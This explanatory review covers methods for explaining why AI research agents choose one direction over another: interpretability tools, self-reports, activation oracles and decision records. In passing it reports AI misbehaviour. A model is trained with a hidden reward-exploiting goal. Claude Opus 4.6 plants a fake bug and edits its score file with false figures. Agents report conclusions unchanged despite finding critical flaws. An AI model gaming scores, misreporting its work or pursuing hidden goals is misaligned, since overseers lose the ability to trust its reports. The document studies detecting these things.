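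Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. In the cosine case, they also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an operator with a finished run may not have.

Another of their examples shows why the strongest influence in a graph isn't always the whole explanation. Other researchers had trained a model with a hidden goal, to satisfy the known biases of the system that scored its answers. One of those biases favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly to this answer, while features for recipes in general contributed more, as if training had made chocolate a habit. Yet when the researchers suppressed the hidden-goal features, the answer changed to "vegetables", so even their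 weak influence was enough to change the outcome. An operator who looked only at the strongest influence would have concluded that the model had a bad habit and missed the hidden goal.

### Preferences that researchers trained in

In the cosine problem, the researchers planted one cause, but a choice between research directions usually depends on several considerations, such as cost, novelty and expected gain. A good account of the choice would give their relative weight. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can give such an account. They trained a model to give considerations particular weights and, without reading its activations, asked it to report those weights.

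They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

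Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, and the training examples never included the weights.

They then used 5,000 fresh choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they would weigh each attribute. They made no choices in these conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from what they had picked.

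| What the reports describe | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reported by the original model without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights for new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

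The figures are correlations between the weights a model reported and the weights it used. To give the models practice, the researchers trained them on correct reports for some of the characters and tested them on the others.

The first row provides a baseline, as did the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's study, who guessed people's reasons without having seen the job applicant's file. The original models could only guess, with almost no success because the weights were random. The trained models' reports must therefore have contained information about the models themselves. The last two rows are harder to interpret because, without that training, a model's view of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer comes from general knowledge, so an outsider might guess those weights too.

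This is the nearest published test to a choice between directions because the researchers set the whole rule that turned the attributes into a choice, and could check how well the model had learned it. With known weights, a contrastive explanation becomes a calculation. The contribution of each attribute to A's lead over B is its weight multiplied by the difference between A and B on that attribute. In an invented version of the weekend example, with three attributes, the agent's report gets the weights wrong:

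| Attribute | A minus B | Weight used | Effect on A's lead | Weight reported | Effect implied by the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | −0.1 | 20 | −2 | 20 | −2 |
| Computing cost | −0.1 | −30 | +3 | −80 | +8 |
| Familiarity of the method | +0.5 | 80 | +40 | 10 | +5 |
| Total | | | +41 | | +11 |

Both sets of weights favour A, so the report predicts the choice correctly. But it gives cost as the main reason, when the agent chose A almost entirely because the method was familiar. Only choices between many pairs of ideas would reveal the mistake.

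With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights, so mistakes like this can easily occur. At 0.74, they account for about 55 per cent. People don't do much better. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of humans was about 0.80.

They don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may also have trained it to say that it prefers them, without any introspection. That wouldn't matter to an operator as long as the reports stayed accurate, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for choices without a short list of stated attributes. A research agent has to work out which attributes matter. It also explains a particular choice, often after hours of work, whereas these models described a general policy. Both models date from 2024.

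### Asking another model to read the activations

Another approach has a second model describe the first model's activations, instead of relying on self-reports. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training questions had known answers. Some asked about the instructions the first model had received, some asked whether a statement was true or a review was positive, and others required the second model to predict the nearby text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

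The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, where a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52. These are improvements, but an operator couldn't rely on answers that are wrong about four times in five, as they were on the secret-word task. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that needed no access to the model's internals did better than the oracle.

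A correct answer may also reveal less about the model than it seems to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Suppose the agent wrote that the jumpy curve points to the optimiser, and the operator asks an oracle why the agent chose A. The oracle might recover that sentence and repeat its reason, which the operator could take as confirmation. Using activations from before the agent wrote any reason would be safer, though the oracle could still guess one from the brief.

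*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts. The order of the options can influence an oracle, as it can an agent. For this reason, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the results. An operator who asks whether an agent favoured the optimiser or the data mix should do the same.

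Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues dispensed with questions that have known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The better the rebuilt version, the higher the reward for the description. They measured success as

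fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation was lost in passing through the text. The reason for a choice could be in the part that was lost.

The descriptions also sometimes invent details of the text the model was reading, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, and the description of its activations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, converted both versions of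 the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme roughly half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

This method also helped trace a tendency to its source. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. If a research agent keeps returning to optimisers, the explanation may also lie in its training, and no record of the run would contain it.

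### Words the model is ready to say

Researchers at Anthropic took another approach in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper for general readers. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, and that people can report only that part.

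Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaged over a thousand texts, this gives a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens computes

scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm rescales the result and W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token. The top of the list consists of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the tool isn't limited to Anthropic's own systems.

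The researchers tested the lens by swapping one word's pattern for another's. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was high on the list, although the word appeared nowhere in the text. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

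In one of their tests, the model saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and learned that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again with a single letter. After a happy outcome, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A. After a sad one, it showed "switch", and the model chose B. Swapping the two patterns reversed the choice in both cases.

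The vision transformer agent faced a similar choice each time it wrote that it would pivot and then proposed another variation on low-rank attention. Someone with access to the agent could have checked whether "repeat" or "switch" was stronger in its activations as it began the next proposal, and whether swapping the two changed what it proposed. The toy test is much simpler, though, because the prompt named both strategies and the answer was one letter long.

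A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the behaviour in question. In another experiment, the models read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", a model asked to name a famous author in the passage's language answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But a model asked to continue the passage still did so in fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that routine processing can bypass the patterns the lens detects.

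This is a serious limitation for the operator's purpose, because a preference for the first item in a list may well be routine in this sense. If so, the lens would miss the same cause that the agent's written reasoning omits. The lens also works only for ideas that fit in a single token, and the patterns it detects make up at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

In an internal coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the turning point and "fake" before any such word appeared in the model's text. It kept showing "fake" while the model wavered between planting the bug and making another honest attempt. In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing its score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false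 figures. The evidence in both cases is a list of words that appeared at revealing moments. It suggests what to test, but without a swap it doesn't establish that the patterns behind those words caused the decision.

### What a check on one research choice would need

None of these studies tested why a research agent chose one direction over another. Their methods could in principle be combined to do so, and the weekend choice of the optimiser over the data mix illustrates what that would require.

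To look inside the model, the operator would need its weights, or help from a developer who has them. A provider's ordinary service normally returns only text, which is enough for replays but not for examining the model's internals. An operator who expects to need an internal explanation should consider running the agent on an open model from the start.

The activations are easy to recover if the operator has kept the exact text. Running the model on that text again recomputes them, and because every token is already fixed, there is no random sampling to reproduce. Saving all the activations during the run would take far more storage than saving the text. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 1.28 megabytes per token, or 128 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. If the provider has withheld part of the reasoning, recomputing won't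 work, and the operator will need activations saved during the run.

The operator also has to know which point in the run to examine. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the planned rhyme in a poem, the change worked only when made at the line break before the second line, where the model formed its plan. A research agent may likewise settle on the optimiser while reading the error curve, long before it writes "I will try A". An attribution graph explains one token, so a graph of the letter A in that sentence might trace it back only to the reasoning just before it.

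Next, the operator forms a hypothesis about a feature. To find one for the jumpy curve, the operator could write many versions of the prompt with jumpy and smooth curves, average the activations for each group and take the difference. That difference might represent jumpiness or something else that varied with it, so the operator should check it on prompts that weren't used to find it. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends causal methods such as activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. With patching, the operator can copy the activations for a smooth curve into the original run without labeling a feature, although the tokens in the two texts have to line up.

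The last requirement is an intervention that shifts the choice. As with a replay, it has to start before the agent writes any reason for choosing A. The operator would then let the model reason and choose 100 times under each condition. In an invented result:

| Change inside the model | Replays that chose A |
|---|---|
| None | 82 of 100 |
| Jumpy-curve feature suppressed | 80 of 100 |
| First-in-list feature suppressed | 47 of 100 |
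| Random pattern of the same size suppressed | 81 of 100 |

The random pattern is a control, because any large disturbance might upset the choice. It had almost no effect, so the drop to 47 is probably specific to list position.

So far this only repeats what reversing the list showed, but one more step can help show how list position affected the choice. Suppose the operator has also found a feature for how promising the model rates A, and it weakens when the first-in-list feature is suppressed. The operator suppresses the first-in-list feature again but holds the "promising" feature at its original strength. If the model goes back to choosing A about 82 times, list position worked by inflating the model's rating of A, and having it rate each idea separately might help. If the model still chooses A only about 47 times, it was taking the first item regardless of its rating, and shuffling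 the list would be a better fix. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this kind of hold to check whether one set of patterns worked through another.

Results that show no effect need more caution. The curve feature may have made no difference, or the model may represent the curve in several places and the operator suppressed only one. Editing activations can also push the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. When an edit to the text and an edit to the activations give different results, the result from the text edit is more trustworthy because the model processes such text in its work.

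Internal checks are therefore most useful after replays have shown that a particular factor changes a decision. They are also the main option when the suspected cause can't be cleanly edited in the text, such as an aim that nobody wrote down. Results from the hidden-goal model are encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate it, and agents that could read descriptions of its activations found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than the baseline methods did. They could succeed even without the training data that had given the model its goal. However, that goal had been planted deliberately, so the agents were looking for something that was certain to exist.

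## Records written while the agent decides

Replays and internal checks both depend on what the scaffold saved when the agent made its choice. Much of this is easy to save then and hard to recover later, so several groups have built agents that record a choice of direction as they make it. The vision transformer agent wrote down a motivation before each experiment, but its log had no place for the options it didn't choose. Some newer designs also record the competing options and use software to enforce rules about what the agent may write.

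### Hypotheses with a stored belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives each hypothesis its own record. The record contains a statement, a testable prediction, any parent hypotheses and a belief, P(H), the agent's current probability that the hypothesis is true.

The agent uses seven tools to work on these records. It can propose a hypothesis, attach evidence to it, change its status, refine it, merge it with others, list the competing hypotheses or open one record in full. Every change adds an entry to a log, and the software never overwrites or deletes old entries. Each entry carries a code calculated from the previous entry, so a later edit would break the chain of codes.

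The software enforces several rules:

- The belief changes only when the agent attaches evidence. If the evidence is a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy.
- The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if P(H) is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2.
- The agent must give a reason for shelving a hypothesis.
- The agent can refine or merge only hypotheses that already have evidence or a verdict.

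The agent states the beliefs itself, and no formula computes them. A reader can still check whether they are reasonable. One hypothesis started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16 after a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule can be written as

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance if it is false)

The odds fell from 0.54 (0.35/0.65) to 0.19 (0.16/0.84). The agent therefore treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. Someone who knows the experiment can judge whether the result deserved that much weight.

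Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three families of crystalline compounds. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to find which crystal structure a fixed machine-learning model of atomic forces favoured for each compound, and explain the pattern. It proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per task and resolved them all. In one run it merged several of its sixteen hypotheses into a final rule with a belief of 0.97. The rules describe the machine-learning model, and nobody has checked them against real crystals.

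In one of these runs, the agent changed direction. It proposed that a well-known electronic effect explained how certain atoms arrange themselves, with a belief of 0.50, and the evidence lowered this to 0.14. A refined version began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. According to Takahara and Mizoguchi, these refutations redirected the search towards a different kind of exception, which became part of the final rule. The log shows that the agent tested the electronic ideas and recorded them as refuted, but finding out whether it would have turned to the other exception anyway would require a replay in which the second test succeeds.

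They also compared the protocol with an agent that planned, acted and replanned, running each three times with the same model. Of that agent's research steps, 83 per cent were tests and none were belief updates. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the protocol's agent had a tool for registering updates, whereas a classifier had to find them in the other agent's ordinary text. The prompts and planning tools also differed.

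None of the seven tools prompts the agent to record why it tests one hypothesis before another. In the weekend example, the registry might hold "the optimiser is the bottleneck" at 0.50 and "the data mix is the bottleneck" at 0.45. The operator would know both options and how strongly the agent believed each when it chose, but the 0.05 gap might not have affected the choice.

The agent also certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis initially rated above 0.7 ended up supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. They suggest automatic checks or an independent auditor.

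Weaker models leave gaps in the record. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent of its hypotheses open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out computations but never attached the results to any of them, so an operator who read only the registry would have missed that work.

### The alternative that nobody wrote down

A registry holds only the hypotheses an agent proposes. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for what agents miss. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 100 tasks, giving 800 runs. Most tasks came from recent scientific papers, and the agents received the background and the unresolved problem but not the published findings. A judging agent then read the logs, code, data and reports and labelled 45 kinds of failure.

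One of these is frame-lock, in which an agent stays within a narrow set of hypotheses. Fei and colleagues point out that if the agent never considers a second hypothesis, the run contains nothing to compare the first one with, so no check can flag the omission.

A process log can address this if the agent has to record another way to frame the question and why it didn't choose it. In the weekend example, the agent might record the possibility that the error had stopped falling because the test data contained mistakes, which would make both A and B irrelevant. The operator could then ask why the agent dismissed that possibility and replay the choice with the dismissal removed.

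The published figures imply that the judge found frame-lock in at most about a quarter of the runs. The true share may be higher, because the judge has to detect that something is missing, and Fei and colleagues treat labels of this type as less reliable than the others.

An extra field probably won't be enough. In a much more common failure, found in 82.5 per cent of the runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. An agent that has to name a better framing might name one and still carry on as before.

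In one run, the agent's score was the average of six parts. One part scored −12.1, and the agent correctly wrote that this part dominated the total. It tried once to improve that part, decided that the available data limited what it could do, and used its remaining effort to raise another part from 0.38 to 0.79, which added about 0.07 to the average. Raising the worst part halfway to zero would have added about 1.0. The log records the agent's diagnosis and its reason for moving on, so the operator can reconstruct the choice fairly well. But the scaffold didn't require the agent to support its claim about the data before it switched to another part.

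Fei and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could reject a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. It could also block further experiments until the agent has tested an alternative framing or given evidence against it.

### One decision after each round

In many scaffolds, the choice of direction depends on several prompts, scores and search rules. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) puts this choice in a single call to a language model after each round of experiments. This controller reads the best solution so far, a log of all earlier rounds, the remaining budget and a survey of published approaches. It then chooses one of four actions: start a new line from the original code, add a new mechanism to the best solution, refine that solution, or stop.

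The reply has seven fields. The first assesses the situation, and the next two set the action. The other four give a goal of at most 40 words, up to three fixed constraints, a rationale and, if the controller stops, a reason for stopping. Because a language model writes its text in order, the assessment can influence the action, but the rationale comes too late to do so. The rationale may still repeat earlier reasoning that did influence the action.

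Code can then override the action. For example, it allows only refining or stopping in the last 30 per cent of rounds. Before that, it turns a fourth extension into a new line if the last three brought no progress. In a ten-round run on CIFAR-100, the best solution improved in the first three rounds but not in the fourth, and the controller started new lines in rounds 5 to 7. No override forced it to, since only one extension had failed. In round 8 it returned to refining the best solution. By then the code no longer allowed new lines, so the rationale might explain why the controller refined rather than stopped, but not why it didn't start a fourth new line. A record should therefore include both the action the model requested and the one the software carried out.

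The rationale may also omit a cause visible in the prompt. In a forecasting run, the first three rounds failed to beat the starting solution. In round 4, the rationale included a review of those failures, and the controller set a new goal of modeling how the data channels affect one another. That round was the first to succeed.

A sample goal in the controller's standing instructions may have suggested the new direction, although the decision looks like one based on evidence. The sample goal was to improve cross-channel modelling on that same dataset. It doesn't fully explain the choice, because it was also there in rounds 1 to 3, when the controller chose other approaches. An operator could test its influence by replaying the round 4 call with a different sample goal. This would take little compute because the whole decision is one call, but the operator would only think of it after reading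 the exact prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested how results changed with the amount of history the controller saw. The forecasting error was 0.4299 when it saw no history, 0.4244 when it saw only the last round and 0.4172 when it saw everything. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the same three settings was 83.71, 84.01 and 84.63 per cent. They report one result per setting, so chance may explain part of the difference. The controller without history also had to start every round from the original code. The test doesn't show whether the rationales named the parts of the history that mattered.

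*TRIZ^a* (2026) describes a loop that keeps a linked trail for each candidate, from the diagnosed problem to the test results and the controller's decision. The log's summary of each round may state only what the agents tried and how it scored, to keep one noisy result from becoming an accepted explanation. However, the controller's decision covers only the goal. Other components draft up to six ideas for reaching it, and the system gives priority to those rated most feasible. To learn why the agent tried a particular mechanism, a reader needs those ratings more than the controller's rationale.

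### A store of one researcher's taste

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate component, kkanbu, chooses the direction. The system's agents train a simulated four-legged robot to find its way between obstacles. Subagents search the literature, write code and analyse results, but their instructions forbid them to set the direction, so they send questions about it to kkanbu. Kkanbu stores one researcher's stances, values and ways of reasoning as a network of linked entries. It retrieves the entries relevant to a question and answers in the researcher's voice, with a confidence score.

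The subagents consult the store when they choose search terms, propose an experiment, decide what to examine in the results, and pick the next open question. The software saves each exchange, so an operator can trace an experiment back to the answer in which it was proposed. But the subagent asking the question decides what context to include, and only prompts stop the other subagents from influencing the direction. The saved exchanges also leave out the interviews used to build the store.

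Before training starts, the subagents fill in a card for each experiment with the motivation, the prediction and the result that would refute it. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment runs. One card required a gain of at least 3 points. The experiment gained 2.6, and the card recorded the prediction as false. If the agents could have set the threshold afterwards, they could easily have called the experiment a success.

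Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice across eleven lines of research to find out what the store contributed. In the second version, the subagents answered the same four kinds of question themselves, using only the shared project description.

| | With the store | Without the store |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted in completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Highest score from training alone | 88.48 | 90.96 |
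| Highest score with a filter added after training | 92.43 | Not tried |
| Experiments that adapt the robot's behaviour at test time | 5 | 0 |

The scores are success rates weighted toward crowded environments. The store didn't clearly improve them, but it seems to have changed what the agents tried. The researcher's profile lists adaptation at test time as one of four areas to search. The agents explored it in five experiments with the store and in none without it. One of the five tested a filter that raised an already trained robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43.

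The difference between the two versions is a good candidate for a contrastive explanation because only one version had the profile. However, a different researcher ran each version, which may have caused some of the difference. The scaffold that both versions shared also contained much of the same taste as the profile. A cleaner test would remove the entry on test-time adaptation from the store and ask the same questions many times.

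The store may also have helped the agents remember failures. Without it, agents in about seven lines of research independently concluded that the example runs used for training were at fault before one of them acted on it.

The record should also include the confidence scores. The system flagged nine of the store's answers as low-confidence, but in five of those cases the store still carried out the subagent's request and attached a warning.

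### From disclosure to a decision record

Journals have started to ask about AI in research, but usually about its use in general. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, now require authors to state which AI tools they used and for which tasks. For the weekend run, the authors could truthfully write that an agent designed and ran the experiments, but readers would learn nothing about A and B from that statement.

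In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026), Trattner argues that journals should also learn which choices AI shaped, since researchers now use AI to help decide what to study. Trattner proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices.

Related proposals suggest what such a record might contain. *Disclosure is not documentation* lists the task, the tool or model, the type of input, the prompt or its category, how people handled the output and how they verified it. *TRACE* (2026) proposes that a research team save, for each piece of work, the original instruction, the material used, every important decision and the reason for it, and each version produced. An agent has to note its own decisions before the session ends. In *TRACE*'s example, a student has forgotten why she used a cut-off in her analysis,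 and her colleagues can recover the number from her code but not the reason.

UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it suggested or which of these the researchers accepted, revised or rejected.

### A minimal record for A or B

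These proposals mostly concern people who work with an AI tool and can answer questions later. An agent that works alone for a weekend needs a record from which someone else can reconstruct and replay the choice. The table shows such a record for the weekend example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Field | Entry | Can the scaffold write it without trusting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
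| Options seen | A, change the optimiser; B, change the data mix | Yes, for the options it showed the model |
| Order | A first, B second | Yes |
| Scores and who gave them | A 7, B 6, both from the agent's own model in one earlier call | Yes, though it can't tell whether the scores are sound |
| Rule applied | The model chooses, with no minimum score and no random draw by the scaffold | Yes |
| Choice | The model asked for A and the scaffold ran A | Yes |
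| Reason for A rather than B | The error jumps from step to step, which a poor data mix would not cause | No |
| Prediction made beforehand | Error falls by at least 0.02 within six hours; if not, try B | No, but it can add the time and lock the entry |
| Exact context | All the text the model received, with the model version and sampling settings | Yes, unless the provider withholds part of it |
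| Who wrote each field | Scaffold, agent or rating model | Yes |

The options field can't include an idea that the model considered but never wrote down. Requiring an alternative framing would help, but the agent would have to write that too.

The reason has to favour A over B, and the prediction should distinguish between the two ideas. If a better data mix would be just as likely to produce the predicted fall in error, success with A won't show that the optimiser was the problem.

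The prediction also includes instructions for what to do if A fails. The scaffold should copy them into the next decision so the plan isn't lost, as the vision transformer agent's plans to pivot may have been.

Ordinary tools already record some of the scaffold's fields. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) released the record of a mathematical run that lasted about nine and a half hours. Its metadata includes the software build, the context window size (258,400 tokens) and the number of compactions (four). To replay a choice made after a compaction, an operator would also need the summary that the model received.

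A field written by the scaffold is trustworthy only if the agent can't edit it afterwards. Linking entries with codes, as in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, isn't enough, because an agent with full access to the log could change an entry and recalculate every code after it. The operator should store the log, or at least the latest code, somewhere the agent can't reach.

### Objections to keeping such records

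People required to give a reason may fill in the field by rote. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that more detailed reporting requirements seem to have made researchers less open about their use of AI. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, a post on an investor's blog, recommends that scientists record their options and expectations before they know the outcome, but warns that people tidy such logs afterwards once others start to score them.

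A lock and a time-stamp prevent an agent from revising its entries later, but the entries may still be uninformative, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice. One partial check is to give a second model the descriptions of A and B and the stated reason, without revealing the agent's choice, and ask which idea the reason favours. If the second model can't tell, the scaffold can reject the entry. A reason that passes may still have had no effect on the choice, so the operator would also need to replay a sample of decisions.

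The International Science Council (2026) also warns against box-ticking and recommends lighter requirements for minor assistance than for AI that replaces a researcher's decisions. Under that approach, an agent could write a full record at each decision point and keep only the ordinary tool log for the commands in between.

Asking the agent to write a record can also change its choice. If it has to write a prediction before it acts, it may prefer the idea whose result is easier to predict. The fields that the scaffold writes in the background don't have this effect, because the model never sees them. To test whether the fields the agent writes do, the operator can resample the choice with and without the request for a reason and a prediction. If the choices differ, the record can still be accurate for the run in which the agent wrote it, but it is a poor guide to how the agent behaves when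 nobody asks for one.

The scaffold could avoid the problem by prompting for the reason after the choice, in a separate copy of the conversation. The request then can't affect the choice, but the answer is an explanation after the fact, like the ones Nisbett and Wilson collected. Prompting afterwards is better for observing the agent's usual behaviour, though an operator who wants the agent to think harder would do better to prompt for the reason beforehand.

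Earlier records can also influence later choices. Tan and colleagues found that agents made much smaller edits when they kept their history, while Wang and colleagues got better results when the controller read the full history. The scaffold can store every record and select which ones to show the model, provided it saves that selection as part of the exact context the model received.

Storing the text takes little space. At about four bytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes 0.4 megabytes, and saving one that size for each of forty decisions takes 16 megabytes. The files needed for a replay can take far more, especially if they include trained models, so a scaffold might save only those that have changed since the last decision.

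Confidentiality is a harder problem. One of Wang and colleagues' runs used clinical interviews to detect depression from speech, and under their licence they released no recordings, transcripts or predictions for individual people. A complete record of that agent's context could contain such material. Jackson and colleagues also describe researchers' unease about what happens to unpublished ideas entered into an AI tool, and a list of rejected directions may contain several ideas the team still hopes to use.

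A team can publish the code calculated from each entry and keep the text private. A reviewer who later receives the text can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the entry since the code was published. Readers without the text still cannot replay the choice.

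## Tools that rebuild the decisions of a finished run

Most operators have no decision record because nobody set one up before the run, so they must find the choices in an ordinary log. Several tools now do part of this work. Transect labels an agent's outputs by activity, and *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs from raw logs how steps and outputs depended on one another. Two tools from October 2026 deal more directly with choices of direction. Atlas displays the options an agent set aside and the reasons it gave, while Open-Endedness Bench compares what an agent wrote with what it ran.

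### What the interviewed researchers couldn't recover

Suh and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built Atlas after interviewing the twelve researchers who had trouble recovering their agents' decisions. One researcher had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another described decisions where the agent had five options and silently picked one as a matter of taste. A third found by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Written plans didn't prevent these problems because they didn't specify which directions to pursue or which hypotheses to prioritize.

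All twelve researchers said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their research question. One followed an agent's top recommendation about 80 per cent of the time when it laid out the options with explicit reasons. Because people act on the reasons an agent displays, it matters whether those are the actual reasons for its choices.

### How Atlas gets its reasons

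Atlas draws a finished run as a trajectory tree. The research goal is at the root, each node below it is one turn by the agent, and the branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Ruled-out directions include a reason for closing them. Clicking a node opens a card that describes the step, its outputs and how it was meant to serve the goal.

Suh and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined researcher who wants to know why models that look up documents still fail at reasoning over long texts. The agent lists six directions and pursues three. According to the tree, it ruled out questions requiring several linked facts because the available literature defined the problem too vaguely. This seems to explain why the run collected few papers on the topic, which the researcher had noticed. But the agent might instead have dropped the topic because its first search found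 few papers. The order of events in the log would help to determine which explanation is right.

The agent writes these reasons itself during the run. Atlas has it repeat a cycle of five phases, in which it explores, picks a direction, analyses, experiments and reflects. When it picks a direction, the prompt requires it to rank the candidates by how much each would advance the goal and to explain why its choice beats the runner-up. It must also list two or three other options as deferred, with a reason for each, unless only one path is plausible. Options it has dropped for good go under "ruled out". The tree uses the same labels, so its text very probably comes from these lines.

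Asking the agent why its selection beats the runner-up is good practice because it calls for a contrastive explanation. However, the prompt has the agent name its selection before giving reasons, so the reasons can't influence the selection, as with the rationales of Wang and colleagues' controller.

The prompt also affects how the tree looks. In the 28 runs that Suh and colleagues used for their main study, the agent took an average of 15.9 turns, or about three cycles, and recorded 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out ones. The prompt calls for two or three deferred options in each of two phases per cycle, so this quota alone would produce 12 to 18 of them. Some may be ideas that the agent wrote down to fill the list and never seriously considered.

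Because the agent must justify its choice by the goal, it is unlikely to report a cause such as list position. The one exception is in the experiment phase, where an agent that tests an easier hypothesis instead of a more central one must name the central one and say why it can't be tested yet. This at least gives the agent a place to admit that convenience affected the choice.

### The comparison and the week of use

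Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and Atlas's agent spent about 84 minutes on each. The researchers then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, taking about 20 minutes per run. The chat transcript contained the same kinds of pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions as Atlas's tree, so the two differed mainly in how easy those directions were to find.

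Fourteen participants rated how well they could follow the agent's decisions on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. All fourteen preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and thirteen reported a lower workload with it. Eight treated the unused directions as a list of possible next steps.

One of them noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it had proposed, and planned to test two of the others. Suh and colleagues had put numerical limits in every brief. The briefs they print require the agent to generate exactly four hypotheses per cycle and select the two most promising. The agent stopped at two because of the brief, so the reasons on the tree could explain at most why it preferred those two.

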